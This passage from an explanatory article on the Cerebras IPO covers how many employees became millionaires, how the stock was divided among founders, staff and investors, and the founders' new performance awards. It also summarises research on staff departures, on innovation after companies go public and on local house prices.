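Most of the gap probably comes from vesting. Sacra counted only stock that people had already earned, whereas Hill's estimate appears to include unvested stock as well. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so more than four in five had worked there less than two years. According to its filings, about $46 billion of the $119 billion of paper gains on options was still unvested.

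| Company and date | Source of the number | Millionaires | Share of headcount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 1992 | Wall Street research firm | At least 2,200 | Nearly 20% of headquarters staff |
| Microsoft, 1999 | Press estimate | About 10,000 | About 33% |
| Google, 2004 | Press report | About 1,140 | 38% to 60% |
| Twitter, 2013 | PrivCo | 1,600 | About 70% |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Hill's model | About 5,100 | 96% |
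| Anthropic, 2026 | Sacra's model, vested stock only | About 2,800, including former staff | At most 53% |
| Cerebras, 2026 | Its chief executive | More than 1,000 | More than 140% of year-end staff |

The percentages also depend on the date of the count. Anthropic's and Twitter's are from around the time of listing, when few people had sold their shares and left, while Microsoft's are from years later, after it had hired thousands of people at higher share prices.

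### Who gained most at Cerebras

Feldman's stake was worth $3.2 billion at the first-day close and Lie's $1.6 billion, according to the Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. The table takes share counts for the two men and the investment firms from Cerebras's IPO prospectus, and for everyone else from the reoffer prospectus. The table's figure for Lie is slightly higher than Bloomberg's because it includes shares held by his spouse. None of the values accounts for the cost of exercising options.

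| Holder | Shares beneficially owned | Value at $311.07 |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Feldman | 10.1 million | $3.2 billion |
| Sean Lie | 5.3 million | $1.7 billion |
| The three other co-founders | 12.5 million | $3.9 billion |
| 1,243 other people, mostly current and former staff | 34.1 million | $10.6 billion |
| Fidelity | 20.4 million | $6.4 billion |
| Benchmark | 17.6 million | $5.5 billion |
| Foundation Capital | 15.3 million | $4.8 billion |
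| Eclipse | 13.5 million | $4.2 billion |
| Alpha Wave | 12.1 million | $3.8 billion |

The five investment firms together held $24.5 billion of stock, more than the founders and the 1,243 others combined. Observer gave higher values for three of the firms, including roughly $6 billion for Benchmark. Its figures for Benchmark and Foundation Capital are close to what their shares were worth at the $350 opening price.

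Foundation Capital had invested only $37 million in total, and its stake was worth about 76 times that at the IPO price, according to The Information's *Cerebras IPO Winners Include Foundation, Benchmark—and OpenAI*. Benchmark had invested $268 million, most of it in the year or so before the IPO, and had made about 12 times its money.

The five founders had $8.7 billion, not much less than the 1,243 others had combined. Feldman's stake alone was about 370 times the others' average of $8.5 million.

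### The founders' new awards

In February 2026, three months before the IPO, the board awarded Feldman and Lie new stock, most of it tied to the company's market value. Feldman can receive up to 5.7 million of these shares and Lie up to 3.3 million, in three equal portions, when Cerebras's market value reaches $75 billion, $150 billion and $250 billion. For comparison, Cerebras granted 11.2 million RSUs to its whole workforce in 2025.

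The company's average market value over 90 trading days must reach the target, and no portion can vest until six months after the IPO. Feldman must still be chief executive at the time, and Lie must be chief technology officer or hold a higher post. They lose any portion that has not vested within nine years of the IPO.

The next table shows the share price needed to reach each target if Cerebras has 243 million shares, and the pre-tax value of each man's portion at that price.

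| Market value target | Share price needed | Feldman's portion | Lie's portion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $75 billion | About $309 | $586 million | $340 million |
| $150 billion | About $617 | $1.2 billion | $679 million |
| $250 billion | About $1,029 | $2.0 billion | $1.1 billion |

The easiest target therefore requires an average price almost as high as the first-day close and roughly three times the 4 December price. The price needed could be higher still if many holders keep their Class B shares, because the formula in the prospectus counts only Class A shares. Issuing more Class A shares would lower it.

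Lie's planned sale of performance-based shares in August is puzzling because those shares had vested in June, while under the published terms no part of the 2026 award could vest before November. The shares may have come from a different award, or the board may have changed the terms.

Feldman and Lie also received RSUs that vest regardless of how the stock performs. The board granted some to bring their stakes into line with the top 10 per cent of comparable executives, and the rest as an annual award. Feldman got 743,902 in total and Lie 495,426, worth about $78 million and $52 million at the 4 December price. The units vest over four or five years, so both men have a good reason to stay even if the company never reaches $75 billion again.

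### How many people leave for start-ups

The best evidence on employee departures comes from US Census records. *IPOs, Human Capital, and Labor Reallocation* (Babina, Ouimet and Zarutskie, 2020) studied 3,400 companies that filed to go public between 1992 and early 2006. About 77 per cent completed their IPOs, and the rest withdrew.

Comparing companies that completed their IPOs with those that withdrew could mislead, since weaker companies may be more likely to withdraw. Babina and colleagues therefore used the movement of the Nasdaq index in the 60 days after each filing. A falling market makes a company more likely to cancel its IPO, for reasons largely unrelated to the company itself. If firms that filed just before a rise later lose more staff than firms that filed in the same year just before a fall, the IPO is the likely cause.

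Babina and colleagues then counted employees who, within three years, had moved to a start-up no more than three years old and were among its five highest earners. On average, 2.3 per cent of employees did this. Completing an IPO raised the rate by 5.3 percentage points. The effect was concentrated among younger and better-paid employees and was larger at high-tech companies. They describe the increase as a doubling, although adding 5.3 points to the average would more than triple it. They found no change in the number of people leaving for established companies.

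Cerebras resembles the companies in the study, which on average had 467 employees and were almost nine years old. If the same effect applied to its 708 employees, about 38 extra people would leave for senior jobs at start-ups over three years. This is a rough guide at best, because the study's employee records came from 31 states that did not include California, and its estimate applies to companies whose IPO plans depended on market conditions.

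It is less clear that wealth makes people leave. In an earlier version of the study, *Going Entrepreneurial?* (2017), Babina and colleagues suggested that employees with valuable stock could better afford to join or fund a start-up. By 2020 they instead favoured the explanation that listed companies take fewer risks and so offer less to people who like to experiment. The abstract of the final version, published in 2025, reports the same movement of high earners to start-ups.

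The records offer little direct support for the wealth explanation. Going public had no significant effect on existing employees' earnings growth, even though earnings included exercised options. But that estimate is imprecise, and it excludes unsold shares.

The start-up figures also leave out people who stop working. One of Google's early massage therapists retired after five years with options worth millions of dollars, according to Deseret News.

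### What happens to inventors and their work

Inventors also leave after IPOs, and the work of those who stay becomes less original. In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, Bernstein (2015) compared companies that completed their IPOs with those that withdrew them, a method Babina and colleagues later adopted. His data covered almost 40,000 patents and nearly 2,000 companies that filed to go public between 1985 and 2003. He measured a patent's quality by how often later patents cited it.

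Going public reduced the average quality of a company's patents by about 40 per cent over five years, but not their number. Andrews (2013), writing about the research for Stanford's business school, reported that inventors at companies that went public were about 18 per cent more likely to leave, and that the quality of patents by those who stayed fell by 48 per cent.

The last result suggests that keeping employees is not enough. Employees may lose interest once they are rich, or managers may steer them towards safer projects. Bernstein found some evidence for the second explanation. The fall in quality was larger where the chief executive did not also chair the board and so had less protection from investors. Feldman had only 5.4 per cent of the votes at Cerebras after the IPO, so he cannot ignore other shareholders for long.

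Companies that went public in Bernstein's study replaced some of what they lost by attracting new inventors and buying other businesses. Acquired patents made up almost a third of their portfolios over the next five years. Bernstein warned in *IPOs and Innovation* (2012) that his results did not show IPOs to be bad for innovation overall. The prospect of an IPO may encourage people to start companies, and inventors who leave may do better work elsewhere.

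### Making staff wealthy and keeping them

Feldman thinks leaders have a duty to make their employees rich. But according to NDTV, he also called large changes in personal wealth "really stressful", whether up or down, and does not want them to distract people from their work.

Stock can keep people in a job as well as free them to leave. Options that employees lose if they resign too soon are commonly called golden handcuffs, as in the Seattle Times' *Stock Options Are Microsoft's `Golden Handcuffs'* (1995). Microsoft's average US salary was only about $43,000 at the time, so leaving could cost an employee far more in options than in pay. Once the options vest, employees no longer have this reason to stay. More than half a dozen senior Microsoft executives resigned or took leave in the first part of 1999, according to Webster. The Mail & Guardian reported Microsoft's estimate that people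 who had recently left had started more than 2,500 companies by then.

Google faced the same fears in 2004, when Reuters warned of a possible brain drain. Ten years later it had 52,069 employees, and its annual revenue had grown from $3.2 billion to $55.5 billion, according to Fortune. Some of its newly rich employees certainly left, but Google could afford to replace them.

Cerebras employees still have a strong financial reason to stay. After the IPO, employees and executives had roughly 15.7 million RSUs left to earn, not counting the founders' performance awards or any that people had forfeited. These were worth $4.9 billion at the first-day close. The same number would be worth about $1.7 billion at the 4 December price, so employees would now lose much less by resigning, especially those whose older shares have already made them rich.

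The company had partly prepared for this. In February it gave Mallick, the chief operating officer, 150,000 RSUs that he earns over 24 months from August 2026, after the IPO. It also adopted a new stock plan at the IPO, partly to attract and keep employees. New grants can replace some of the value employees lost as the share price fell, but at $105.36 the company needs almost three times as many RSUs as at $311.07 to offer the same value, and issuing more dilutes other shareholders.

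These reasons to stay don't show how many people have stayed. Cerebras will have to give its headcount in its annual report for 2026, due early next year, but the total could rise even if many people left. Babina and colleagues found that companies that completed an IPO then grew about 23 percentage points a year faster than they would have otherwise. They also had to pay more to recruit, as the pay rise that new employees got on joining was 8.7 per cent larger.

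Feldman's career offers some support for his view, since four former SeaMicro colleagues joined him again to found Cerebras. Employees who have done well under a chief executive may leave and still want to work for that person later.

### House prices nearby

New millionaires often want houses, and Hartman-Glaser and colleagues tried to measure the effect on prices. They studied California IPOs from 1993 to 2017, comparing homes within 10 miles of each company's headquarters with others in the surrounding area, before and after the IPO. Prices near the headquarters rose by an extra 1.0 per cent after the company filed to go public and 0.8 per cent after it sold the shares. They got these figures after subtracting about 0.6 per cent, because prices near these headquarters tended to rise faster anyway.

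The end of the lock-up had almost no effect on house prices on average, although that is when employees can first sell their shares. Californian banks may lend to employees because they hold stock, even if they cannot yet sell it, or buyers may use other savings. *Cash to spend*, in its published version (Hartman-Glaser, Thibodeau and Yoshida, 2023), puts the increase in house prices around the filing and the share sale at 0.7 to 0.9 per cent. It also found that the change in prices after the lock-up depended on how the stock had performed since the IPO. Cerebras's shares were worth about half the IPO price when its lock-up ended, so this pattern would not favour people selling houses nearby.

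According to Rice Business, a study by Alexander Butler, Larry Fauver and Ioannis Spyridopoulos found that IPOs typically boosted local jobs, consumer spending and property. The Diff, however, notes that the overall effect of IPOs on house prices is hard to distinguish from zero.

Even if the 0.8 per cent estimate is right, that is only $16,000 on a $2 million house. Cerebras is based in Sunnyvale, within 10 miles of Apple, Google and Nvidia, so the effect of its millionaires on local house prices would be very difficult to detect.
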